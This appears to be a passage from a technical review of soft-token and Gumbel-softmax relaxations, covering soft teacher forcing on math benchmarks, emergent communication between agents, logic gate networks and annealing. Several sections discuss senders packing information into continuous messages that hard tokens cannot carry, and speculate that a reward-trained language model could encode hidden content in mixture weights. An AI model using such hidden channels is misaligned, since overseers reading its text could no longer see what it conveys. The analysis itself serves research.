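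| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, answers only | 14.00 | 12.40 | 49.92 | 40.71 |
| Teacher forcing, with solutions | 44.70 | 14.44 | 59.86 | 38.19 |
| Label smoothing | 41.53 | 15.16 | 59.73 | 39.05 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.38 | 15.04 | 59.78 | 39.45 |
| Coconut | 13.59 | 10.08 | 45.16 | 34.96 |
| Soft teacher forcing | 49.28 | 16.20 | 61.49 | 42.06 |

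The gain of 4.58 points on GSM8K means that the model solved about 60 more of the 1,319 test problems, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The other gains are less certain. On AQuA, which has only 254 test problems, the model trained without solutions was the stronger baseline, and soft teacher forcing beat it by just 1.35 points. With full mixtures, the method also raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 to 4.1 points in all seven Gemma, Llama and Mistral models that the researchers tried.

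For each method, Fahes and colleagues chose the training length that gave the highest average accuracy. The reported gain for the smallest Gemma model is 2.61 points, but at equal training lengths the difference was −0.53 points after 5,000 steps, +3.75 after 10,000 and +0.89 after 15,000.

Label smoothing softens the target instead of the input. The model learns to give the correct token slightly less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary. Label smoothing did worse on GSM8K, which shows that softening alone doesn't produce the gain, but spreading out predictions may itself hurt accuracy on such problems. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) penalized spread-out predictions instead and raised another small model's GSM8K accuracy from 49.1 to 58.2 percent.

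Coconut, the weakest method in the table on all four datasets, replaces the whole written solution with hidden states. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) feed the model's last hidden state, the vector it normally uses to compute token probabilities, back in as the next input. With GPT-2, they scored 34.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 42.9 percent for written solutions. With Gemma2-2B, the method did worse than training on answers alone. When Fahes and colleagues translated the hidden states into tokens, they mostly found repetitions of the marker that introduces the answer.

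Not all reasoning in continuous vectors fails this way. *SIM-CoT* (2025) attributes Coconut's collapse to a lack of supervision for individual reasoning steps. A newer method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) scores 68.13 percent on GSM8K, compared with 68.41 percent for written solutions.

### The same model with soft tokens

Fahes and colleagues also tested transfer more directly by running the fine-tuned models on soft tokens. In soft decoding, the model feeds each predicted distribution back in as a mixture while working through the solution, then writes the answer in hard tokens. Mixed decoding gives equal weight to the soft token and the most probable hard token. The GSM8K scores below are for the version trained on full mixtures.

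| Decoding | Teacher forcing | Soft teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, greedy | 44.70 | 48.52 |
| Mixed | 43.99 | 46.50 |
| Soft | 41.62 | 43.31 |

After soft teacher forcing, the model is 5.2 points more accurate under hard decoding than under soft decoding. This discretization gap is wider than the 3.1 points found after ordinary teacher forcing, because training on mixtures raised accuracy by 3.8 points under hard decoding but only 1.7 under soft decoding.

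This is less surprising than it seems, because soft decoding also differs from the training conditions. In training, the model computed every soft token from a correct prefix, and the program usually mixed in some of the correct token. In soft decoding, each mixture depends on earlier mixtures, and nothing corrects them. The model did, however, keep training on inputs like those it would receive in deployment, because about a third of the training inputs had an α below 0.01 and were practically hard tokens.

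*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied soft decoding in three 32-billion-parameter models that had not been trained on mixtures. In one of the models, the researchers examined how the layers processed soft tokens that put a weight of 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another with a different meaning. Signs of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, after which the heavier token's continuation dominated. If fine-tuned models behave similarly, a mixture acts much like its heaviest token, and what a model learns on one should largely apply to the other. The same behavior removes much of the supposed benefit of soft decoding. *Soft Thinking* (2025), which introduced the technique, reports higher accuracy than ordinary decoding, but Wu, Lu and colleagues found it 2.3 to 6.4 points worse on average than sampling hard tokens.

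### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, Fahes and colleagues trained a version on soft tokens alone, with α fixed at 1. It scored 44.70 on GSM8K, the same as teacher forcing, and they conclude that the gain requires mixing in the correct tokens. However, they decoded this version softly, so the comparison changes both training and decoding. Among the soft-decoded models, training on soft tokens alone did help. This version did better than the one trained with teacher forcing (41.62) and slightly better than the one trained on full mixtures with random weights (43.31).

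A cleaner test fixed the mixing weight α at values up to 1 in steps of 0.1, and accuracy was clearly lower than with random weights. The distribution of the random weights also mattered. With top-5 mixtures, weights drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.1) gave 49.28 on GSM8K, while weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gave 47.52. Using a coin flip to insert either the correct token or the soft one, instead of blending them, gave 48.63, so blending added little on GSM8K. But on MATH, the coin-flip version scored 13.44, below teacher forcing.

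The choice of what to blend in had a similar pattern:

| Blended with the correct token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (teacher forcing) | 44.70 | 14.44 |
| Hidden state | 46.81 | 14.40 |
| Most probable token only | 48.35 | 13.76 |
| Full mixture | 48.52 | 15.48 |
| Top-5 mixture | 49.28 | 16.20 |

Hidden states did worse than vocabulary mixtures. Fahes and colleagues point out that a hidden state, unlike a mixture, can lie outside the region that the vocabulary spans. The version in the third row blends in the model's most probable token, which changes the input only where that token is wrong. More surprisingly, this was enough for most of the gain on GSM8K, which suggests that exposure to its own mistakes helped the model more than soft inputs did. But the MATH results don't support this explanation.

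Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings did not work as well as softening the inputs. The researchers took the noise method from *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which had used it to greatly improve a model's instruction following. The best of seven noise levels reached 45.55 on GSM8K, and none beat teacher forcing on MATH.

Finally, the researchers computed the soft tokens recursively, feeding each one back in to produce the next. Accuracy fell when they used more than a few passes. Gu and colleagues had seen mixing errors accumulate similarly in translation.

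### Does closeness to teacher forcing explain the gain?

Fahes and colleagues conjecture that recursion hurts because it departs from teacher forcing, which pretraining used, and that fine-tuning should stay close to teacher forcing. Using hidden states alone, with no correct tokens mixed in, gave poor results that fit this idea (21.00 on GSM8K and 0.92 on MATH).

Closeness to ordinary teacher forcing can't explain the gain, though, because teacher forcing itself scores lower. At most, closeness limits how far training can usefully depart from teacher forcing, and even that limit predicts the results poorly. A fixed α of 0.1 leaves the correct token at least 90 percent of the weight everywhere, which is closer to teacher forcing than random weights that average 0.5, yet it did worse. The scheduled sampling baseline also used top-5 mixtures and replaced about a quarter of the correct tokens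 over the whole of training. The coin-flip version replaced half and still scored 2.25 points higher on GSM8K.

Recursion moves training further from teacher forcing, and it also leaves the soft tokens with less information about the correct solution, while the targets still follow that solution word for word. Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling concerned the same kind of conflict between inputs and targets. The fall in accuracy could come from this conflict rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

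Another possible explanation is that unreliable inputs force a model to use the question and earlier steps instead of copying from the last few tokens. In *Masked Thought*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced 40 percent of the solution tokens with random ones while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 41.6 to 47.1 percent. This gain was as large as that of soft teacher forcing but used only hard tokens. Replacing tokens with a blank mask gave 46.7 percent. In their tests, noise worked best when it left some solution tokens intact and destroyed the meaning of the others. Gaussian noise on every embedding doesn't do this, so its failure doesn't rule out the explanation. Blending in random tokens with the same Beta weights would be a better control.

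Chen and colleagues saw no gain from replacing tokens with samples from the model's own predictions at ordinary temperatures, whereas Fahes and colleagues gained 3.65 points by blending in the model's most probable token. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so Chen and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either.

### Limits of the evidence

All the tests of soft teacher forcing concern mathematics and use models with at most 9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. This may limit how far a model can adapt to mixtures, so training all the parameters could give a different discretization gap.

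For behavior trained by a reward, the more important limit is that this method never scores mixtures. The targets are always correct hard tokens, so the model can't get a better score with an output that no hard text could match. The results show that a model can take mixtures as input during training and produce better hard text afterwards, but they don't show what happens when a reward model also takes the mixtures as input.

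## Agents trained to communicate through softened messages

Unlike soft teacher forcing, experiments on learned communication reward a model for producing a useful mixture. Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, share a reward for solving a task that requires information from both, and they start without a common language. During training, the sender's message consists of continuous numbers, so gradients can pass from the receiver's mistakes back to the sender, but in use the message must consist of discrete symbols. The sender can therefore learn to put information into the continuous message that discrete symbols can't carry. The scores below measure success at games and simple navigation tasks, not honesty, refusal or similar behavior.

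### How noise turns a number into a bit

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used noise to prevent this. In one of their tasks, each of two agents sees a handwritten digit and must name the digit that the other one sees. At each step an agent can send a single bit. Its network computes a real number m, and the other agent receives

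in training: logistic(m + noise)

in use: 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there were no noise and the agents could send only one message. The sender could represent the ten digits by the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the receiver could learn to name every digit correctly. In use, the threshold would turn the first five values into 0 and the other five into 1. The receiver could then name at most one digit correctly for each of the two values, so it would be right only 20 percent of the time.

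Noise makes such a code unreliable during training. The table shows the effect at σ = 2, the value that Foerster and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

| Sender's number m | Received in training, about two-thirds of the time | Chance of landing above 0.5 | Received in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.92 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.98 | 84% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 98% | 1 |
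| 8 | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 1 |

Because of the noise added in training, a receiver could get 0.7 whether the sender's number, m, was 0.5 or 2. But the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends, so noise hardly changes what the receiver gets when m is 8. Raising m from 2 to 4 makes the message more reliable, which raises the reward, so training pushes the sender's numbers away from zero. Once they are far from zero, the receiver gets almost the same values in training as in use.

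The amount of noise needed depends on how much the sender could gain from extra levels. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the usable range of m is about 10 wide and that a receiver can reliably distinguish two values only if they are at least six standard deviations apart. At σ = 2 that distance is 12, which leaves room for one value at each end. At σ = 0.5 it is 3, so about four values fit. With four values, a receiver could name 40 percent of the digits in training but only 20 percent in use.

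Foerster and colleagues report that adding noise to the agents' messages was essential for successful training. With noise of σ = 0.5, agents that could send only one bit kept about 70 percent of their training reward when their messages became discrete. Agents with four bits, enough for ten digits, earned slightly more reward with discrete messages than in training, presumably because the noise was gone. When agents trained without noise, their messages did not settle into single bits. In another task, a riddle in which prisoners communicate through a light switch, the sender's numbers stayed clustered around the middle without noise and split into two groups with it.

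They also trained agents to choose hard messages by trial and error, which avoids the mismatch. These agents failed to learn the digit task, while those with soft messages solved it. At the start of training, a hard message earns the same average reward whichever bit it contains, because the receiver hasn't yet learned to use the bit. The gradient through a soft message depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it can still indicate how to improve the message.

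### From bits to words

A message made of words offers many more ways to hide information. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the sender saw a photograph, and the receiver had to pick it out from among 127 others. The sender could use up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, none of which had any meaning at first. The receiver was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state after each.

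Havrylov and Titov objected to training with Gumbel-softmax mixtures because real-valued messages can encode much more than discrete ones, and because a recurrent receiver can show "completely different dynamics" when its input switches to discrete words. In their experiments, this switch lowered the success rate by up to 20 percent.

Limited capacity in the hard messages probably doesn't explain this drop. Zhang (2024) argues in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* that games of this kind usually need only one or two symbols, because randomly chosen photographs rarely show similar things. Havrylov and Titov found no significant improvement from allowing more than two words. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 100 million messages, far more than the game required. A hard code sufficient for the game therefore existed, but training on mixtures gave the agents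 little reason to learn it.

Havrylov and Titov therefore used the straight-through version, so the receiver read discrete words from the start of training. Training with a policy gradient usually took about five times as many updates and produced less successful codes. With single-word messages, however, the policy gradient did better. Havrylov and Titov suggest that in this easier case, an unbiased gradient matters more than a less noisy one.

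They also checked how badly the straight-through estimator's bias affected training. After the first 400 updates, the estimated gradient was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99 percent of the time, so a small step in its direction would still improve the real objective. With the trained model, choosing the most probable word at each position worked slightly but consistently better than sampling.

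### A success at temperature 1

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, found a much smaller loss with soft messages. Their agents move around a simulated plane with colored landmarks. Each agent has a private goal that may involve another agent, such as getting the red agent to go to the blue landmark, and has to communicate it with abstract symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel trained the agents using Gumbel-softmax with the temperature fixed at 1, then sampled hard symbols at test time.

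| | Reward in training | Reward at test |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | −0.919 | −0.920 |
| Communication | −0.332 | −0.392 |

Communication improved the reward by 0.587 in training and by 0.528 in testing. The change to hard symbols therefore removed about 10 percent of the benefit.

Gumbel noise could be one reason. With only two symbols, a Gumbel-softmax message depends on the difference between two Gumbel draws, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. At a relaxation temperature of 1, the message is then

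logistic(difference in logits + noise)

This unit is almost the same as the one Foerster and colleagues used with σ = 2. The noise pushes the sender toward clear choices, even though a fixed temperature of 1 sounds very soft.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, since the mixtures that failed for Havrylov and Titov also contained Gumbel noise. But Mordatch and Abbeel's vocabulary had at most 20 symbols, and a penalty on rarely used ones led the agents to use even fewer. Messages were typically short, such as a symbol for "go to" followed by one for a color. The agents also kept sending symbols as they moved, which may have given them chances to correct misunderstandings.

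The scoring may also have hidden some errors. Without communication, the agents headed for the middle of all the landmarks, which suggests that getting closer earned partial credit. Havrylov and Titov counted only exact identifications. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, they don't show which difference mattered most.

### Comparisons on hard messages

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same agents with five kinds of message and evaluated them all with discrete messages. In the matching task, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255 and must decide whether all the numbers match. In the navigation task, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach. The third task has ten agents and only two numbers to match, but a random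 bit in the message flips half of the time. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Training method | Message in training | Matching (maximum 5) | Navigation | Flipped bits (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster's noisy unit | Soft | 4.60 | −22.3 | 9.90 |
| Foerster's unit, straight-through | Hard | 4.67 | −30.0 | 9.91 |
| Gumbel-softmax | Soft | 4.59 | −21.5 | 9.89 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | Hard | 4.76 | −24.2 | 9.84 |
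| Straight-through without noise | Hard | 4.97 | −32.2 | 5.14 |

Training with hard messages helped a little in the matching task, but both soft methods had better average scores in navigation. That advantage is uncertain because the navigation scores varied widely between runs. Soft training with noise can therefore produce agents that communicate well in hard bits, at least for messages of a few bits.

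The matching task also confirmed that noise pushes messages away from zero. The average size of the sender's number stayed below 0.5 without noise, but approached 1.8 with the two soft methods and exceeded 2 with their straight-through versions. The agents trained without noise were close to the maximum reward after 5,000 iterations, before the others had begun to improve. But when bits were flipped, the noise-free agents did about as well as guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that noise helps agents explore different codes until they find one that tolerates errors.

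*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) is a longer version of the study that adds harder tasks and a different learning algorithm. With these additions, the straight-through version of Foerster's unit was the only method that never failed. The Gumbel methods did worse in navigation under the new algorithm. The researchers attribute this to decoding, because the Gumbel methods still sampled their bits when in use, whereas Foerster's unit applied a fixed threshold.

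Agents don't always need noise during training to communicate well through discrete messages. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) trained agents on plain continuous messages and rounded the numbers only when testing. A message typically contained 100 numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels. Agents had to identify objects, images or sentences, or assign a sentence to its category. Rounding barely affected their performance, which matched that of agents trained with rounding. In the hardest version of the image game, both groups reached 96 percent accuracy.

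Rounding to ten levels changes each number only slightly, and a small error in one of a hundred numbers rarely matters, whereas choosing the largest entry of a mixture discards all the others. The discretization gap should therefore depend on how much of the soft message the hard one preserves. Carmeli and colleagues saw signs of this when they reduced the number of levels. Agents trained with rounding achieved the best results with only two levels per number when messages were 50 numbers long, while agents whose messages were rounded only at test time needed more than four.

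Gumbel-softmax did much worse than rounding in the same games. Its senders produced only 116 distinct messages for about 1,000 different sentences, even when a message could contain several words, while the rounded messages were all different. Carmeli and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete communication, so it doesn't measure the loss from switching from softened to discrete words.

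The relaxation temperature also affects what the sender puts into its hard messages. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an eight-bit number and a receiver some of its bits. The sender needed to transmit only the missing bits, using a single symbol out of 1,024. Agents trained at lower temperatures sent hard messages with close to the minimum information needed, while those trained at higher temperatures included more unnecessary information. They analyzed only agents that had learned the task, so the results don't show how often soft training failed.

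*Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) still trains its listener on soft messages and replaces them with the most probable symbols for evaluation. *VQEL* (2025) argues that making messages discrete only after training creates a mismatch between training and use. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) builds on a method that adds noise to the sender's number and then rounds it, so agents can learn by backpropagation while exchanging discrete messages.

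A discrete channel can also make training more stable. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compares Gumbel-softmax messages with continuous ones of the same size. Accuracy on new examples was similar, but 5 of 20 training runs collapsed with continuous messages and none of 20 collapsed with Gumbel-softmax.

### A language model as sender and receiver

A language model that takes its own soft tokens as input resembles both the sender and the receiver, since each step passes a message to the next. Communication games already contain this loop. In *EGG*, a software toolkit by Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), a sender that produces several symbols receives each relaxed symbol as input before producing the next.

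If a language model learns from a reward through such a loop, it could come to encode information in the exact weights of a mixture. A mixture of 60 percent "good" and 40 percent "fine" might come to mean something different from one of 70 and 30 percent, although greedy decoding turns both into "good". Hard decoding would then lose information even if one word clearly outweighed the others in every soft token. The communication experiments suggest that this is most likely when the extra information raises the reward and nothing disturbs the weights during training.

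Language models can learn to use continuous messages. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, connected two models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They kept the models fixed and trained a small adapter to pass four vectors of 128 numbers between them. On science questions that required two facts, one given to each model, accuracy was 72.6 percent without messages and 80.8 percent with them. Substituting messages from a different question lowered accuracy to 46.8 percent, so the receiver was using their content. At 16 bits per number, the four vectors can hold 8,192 bits, while four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold about 60. The study did not compare the vectors with a text channel, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain if the models exchanged text.

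The analogy between these agents and a pretrained language model has limits. The agents invent their code from scratch, whereas the language model has already learned what hard tokens mean. Wu, Lu and colleagues found that such a model treats a mixture much like its heaviest token, so it would first have to learn to use the weights of the other tokens. Messages are also the main or only link between the agents, but a transformer can use intermediate results from its earlier steps. It therefore has less need to put information into the token, and may lose less when the token becomes hard.

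The remedy doesn't transfer perfectly to language models either. Two agents can push every message to an extreme without losing anything, because their symbols can take on any meaning during training. A language model often spreads its probability over several suitable words, so the same pressure would make its text less varied.

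## Temperature annealing in logic gate networks and program synthesis

Annealing lowers the relaxation temperature during training to deliberately harden soft choices, whereas noise hardens the agents' messages as a side effect. If annealing works, little mismatch should remain when the model switches to hard choices. Logic gate networks are good for testing this because researchers can measure their discretization gap directly. The scores below are for image classification and inferring short programs, not for behaviors such as honesty or refusal.

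### Networks made of logic gates

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. AND, for example, returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. There are 16 possible gates of this kind, and a network built from them runs very efficiently on ordinary chips. To make the choice of gate trainable, each node computes a mixture of all 16:

output = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(a, b)

Here a and b are the outputs of two nodes in the previous layer, and gᵢ is a smooth version of gate i. AND becomes a × b, which is correct for bits and also accepts values between 0 and 1. The weights wᵢ are a softmax of 16 logits at relaxation temperature τ. The nodes of the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total output. At inference, each node keeps only the gate with the largest logit.

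In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) scored standard six-layer networks with soft gates and with hard gates. The accuracy gap on new images averaged 0.17 percentage points for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1.31 points for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Both versions classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so training accuracy would not have revealed the gap.

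When Yousefi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, the deeper ones had larger discretization gaps during training, and these took longer to shrink. Compounding errors probably explain part of this. If inputs that should be 1 arrive as 0.9, an AND gate returns 0.81, and after four layers of AND gates the value is 0.19. In the 12-layer network, almost half of the nodes were still about as far from settling on a single gate as untrained nodes. Most of these were in the early layers, so their blurred outputs affected all the later ones. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead attributes the discretization errors and the trouble with depth to how each node's parameters encode its gate.

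Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98 percent by adding Gumbel noise to the logits and using the straight-through estimator, so that each node applied a single gate in the forward computation. Their networks reached the standard network's best hard accuracy 4.5 times faster and had no undecided nodes. Noise alone reduced the gap, and the straight-through version reduced it further but took somewhat longer to converge.

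They attribute the improvement to a smoother loss. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

loss without noise + π²/(12τ²) × total curvature

where the total curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the scaled logits. Minimizing this sum favors flat regions, where a change from soft to hard gates should matter less. But the approximation leaves out terms that grow as 1/τ³, so it is least reliable at low temperatures, where the predicted smoothing is strongest.

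### Hard and soft forward passes

In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) compared forward passes that used either a mixture of gates or a single gate, each with and without Gumbel noise, at several fixed temperatures. Kim also split the discretization gap into a selection gap, which is the accuracy lost when the top gate replaces the mixture, and a computation gap, which is the accuracy lost when a true logic gate replaces that gate's smooth version. The computation gap is zero on images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, because the smooth and true gates give the same outputs for those inputs.

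The table gives selection gaps, in percentage points, for six-layer networks on black-and-white digits. The first number is the gap at the end of training, and the second is the largest gap during training.

| Forward pass in training | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.0 / 0 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 24 |
| Mixture with noise | 0.7 / 2 | 0.2 / 7 | 0.2 / 17 | 2.1 / 40 |
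| Single gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Single gate with noise | −40 (training failed) | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 |

The third row has zeros because the network applies the same gate in training as in use, and the temperature τ affects only the gradient. With noise, a node sometimes applies a different gate in training, but this becomes rare as its probabilities concentrate on one gate. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses the same hard forward pass for both the gates and the wiring between them.

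Kim concludes that the hard forward pass closes the gap and that noise does not. The curvature argument assumes a soft forward pass, and the two noisy methods had very different gaps despite identical noise. Kim's case is convincing about the forward pass but less so about noise. On digits, noise raised the peak gap of mixtures from 24 to 40 points, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the peak from 9 to 3.5 points, which agrees with what Yousefi and colleagues saw there.

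Foerster and colleagues found that noise pushed messages toward 0 or 1, but in Kim's digit networks it left more nodes without a dominant gate. With noisy mixtures, 45 to 66 percent of the nodes in each layer gave one gate more than 90 percent of the weight, compared with 75 to 96 percent without noise. This may be because each class score combines the outputs of thousands of nodes, so the noise in any single node averages out and the network needs less protection against it.

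Even without annealing, most of the gap closed because the logits can grow during training. At τ = 2, the gap for noise-free mixtures fell from 24 points to 0.6. The weights depend only on the ratio of logits to temperature, so doubling every logit has the same effect as halving τ. Suppose one gate's logit exceeds the 15 others by 3. Its weight is 0.23 at τ = 2, 0.57 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.5. To reach a weight of 0.9, it needs a lead of 9.8 at τ = 2 but only 2.5 at τ = 0.5. Training that ends at too high a temperature therefore leaves a gap unless the logits have had time to grow.

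Closing the gap did not make the hard networks much more accurate. All four methods reached 58.0 to 58.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, each at its best temperature. The hard forward pass did speed up training. Without noise, it needed about 500 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy on digits, while noisy mixtures needed 15,000 to 38,000.

A poorly chosen temperature reduced accuracy far more than the selection gap did. For single gates with noise, accuracy at low temperatures fell from about 98 to 51 percent on digits and from 58 to 19 percent on CIFAR-10. Kim calls the digits result near-random, although guessing would be right only about 10 percent of the time. The gap of −40 points implies that the noisy network used in training was near-random, at about 11 percent. Kim's explanation is that at a low temperature, almost all of the gradient goes to the gate that the noise selected, so training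 reinforces that gate even if it is a poor one. Without noise, single gates stayed above 97 percent on digits, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 still varied by 7 points with the temperature, even though their selection gap was always zero.

Kim's remedy, CAGE, keeps the hard forward pass and anneals only the gradient's temperature, lowering it from 3 toward 0.5 as the nodes become more certain. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy at 57.6 percent or higher in every setting.

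### Cooling too early

Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, tested the speed of annealing directly. In their system, one network takes input-output examples and generates a program to explain them. The program is built from a vocabulary of 512 tokens, which have no meaning at first. A second network executes the program one token at a time, and both networks train together through Gumbel-softmax mixtures.

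The test used programs that shift a list to the left by one to five places. The relaxation temperature fell from 8 to 0.5 for the program's tokens and from 2 to 0.5 for the intermediate results of its execution, then stayed at 0.5 for the rest of the 100,000 training steps. Only the time spent cooling differed:

| Steps spent cooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 | 1.00 |

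All the schedules ended at the same temperature, so the final temperature can't explain the failures. After the fastest schedule, the network did not recover even with another 99,000 steps at a temperature of 0.5. The accuracies are averages over three runs, so the 0.41 average may combine successful and failed runs.

Kim's analysis of the gradient suggests why early cooling can be permanent. For a mixture, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of option j is

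(δ/τ) × wⱼ × (gⱼ − ḡ)

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the mixture's output, wⱼ is the option's weight, gⱼ is its output and ḡ is the output of the whole mixture. As one option takes over, the weights of the others approach zero, and its own output becomes indistinguishable from the mixture's. Every gradient then vanishes. With two options whose logits differ by 1, the factor that multiplies their difference in output is 0.20 at τ = 1 and 0.21 at τ = 0.5, but only 0.0005 at τ = 0.1. Cooling at that point freezes whichever option is ahead, even if it leads by accident.

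This can only partly explain the failed programs, because 0.5 is not a very low temperature. The tokens in this system also have no meaning until the second network learns to execute them. At a temperature of 8, each training example adjusts many tokens a little. If the temperature drops before the tokens have useful meanings, each noisy sample concentrates on a few of them, and training may reinforce accidental choices, as it did in Kim's noisy networks.

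Macfarlane and colleagues execute the soft program because drawing hard tokens at the end would introduce a mismatch, so the accuracy of 1.00 does not show that the gap between soft and hard tokens was zero. Still, the tokens became distinct enough to interpret. One meant a shift by one place and another a shift by two, and the system combined them to make longer shifts.

### When every choice is nearly certain

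Successful annealing does not guarantee a good hard network. Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that a soft network can be optimal, with nearly all of each node's probability on one gate, while the hard network made from it is far from the best hard network.

The proof uses a simple kind of network. Suppose 1,000 nodes each choose between a gate that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1, and the correct output is a total of 10. If every node gives the second gate a weight of 0.01, the soft total is 10. But the most probable gate at every node returns 0, so the hard total is 0, even though a hard network in which ten nodes return 1 would give the correct total. With more nodes, the weight on the second gate can be smaller, and the hard total is still off by 10.

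Text can have the same problem. If a model gives a word a 1 percent probability at each of 1,000 positions, the word's total weight in the soft text is 10. Sampling would produce the word ten times on average, but greedy decoding may never produce it. Rewarding the total use of a word could therefore train a behavior that appears under sampling but not under greedy decoding.

In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, hardening the gates before the end of training generally gave better hard networks than hardening them afterwards. On one small architecture, training with soft gates throughout and then taking the top gates gave 64.63 percent accuracy. Hardening all the gates at once after 400,000 of 600,000 steps gave 66.41 percent, and hardening each gate when the gradient indicated that this would lower the loss gave 66.25 percent. Gerlach suggests that time to adapt to hard computation matters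 more than the exact schedule. CAGE did worse than late hardening on this architecture, with 63.32 percent, but slightly better on a larger version.

### Bias and noise in the gradient

The discretization gap is the difference between a trained model's scores in relaxed and discrete form. A biased gradient is a separate problem that affects which model training produces. Even with a hard forward pass, it can lead training to a poor model that scores equally badly in both forms.

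Lowering the temperature of a Gumbel-softmax sample reduces the bias at the price of more noise. Take two tokens with equal logits, and let the reward be B's weight in the mixture, so that A scores 0 and B scores 1. With hard sampling, the derivative of the average reward with respect to B's logit is 0.25. The relaxed gradient behaves as follows:

| Relaxation temperature | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
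|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.03 |

At τ = 1, the gradient has low variance but is a third too small. At τ = 0.01, it is right on average, but its standard deviation is eight times the value it estimates. The variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ because rare near-ties contribute a growing share of the gradient. At low temperatures, reducing τ by a factor of ten therefore requires about ten times as many samples for the same precision. Annealing produces biased gradients early in training, when a rough direction is enough, and noisy ones later, when bias would matter more.

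The temperature also affects how quickly networks learn when only the gradient is soft. In the 12-layer networks that Yousefi and colleagues trained with the straight-through version, the gap was small at every temperature. But the networks took 440,000 steps to come within one point of their best accuracy at τ = 0.25, 972,000 at 0.01 and 1,342,000 at 2. The best accuracy was 57.8 percent at τ = 1, 57.3 at 0.25, 54.7 at 0.01 and 49.0 at 2.

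### What annealing leaves in straight-through gradients

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, argue that annealing need not remove the bias of the straight-through estimator. They compared straight-through Gumbel-softmax with plain mixtures for training their image generators. Their analysis considers one token at a time and assumes a smooth reward with limited curvature.

For plain mixtures, they limit the error in the reward to a constant times the variance of the token embeddings, in line with the earlier second-order estimate. For the straight-through estimator, they bound the bias of the gradient by

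C × average distance between hard and soft token + terms that shrink with τ and the variance

They call the first term a first-order bias and argue that it persists as τ approaches zero whenever the model is less than certain and the reward has a nonzero slope at the most likely token.

The argument is only a proof sketch, and it wrongly relies on the soft token staying away from the hard one. For the same noise, the two converge as τ falls. An upper bound on the bias also can't prove that any bias remains. However, C depends on how sharply the soft token responds to the logits, which grows like 1/τ, so the product need not vanish.

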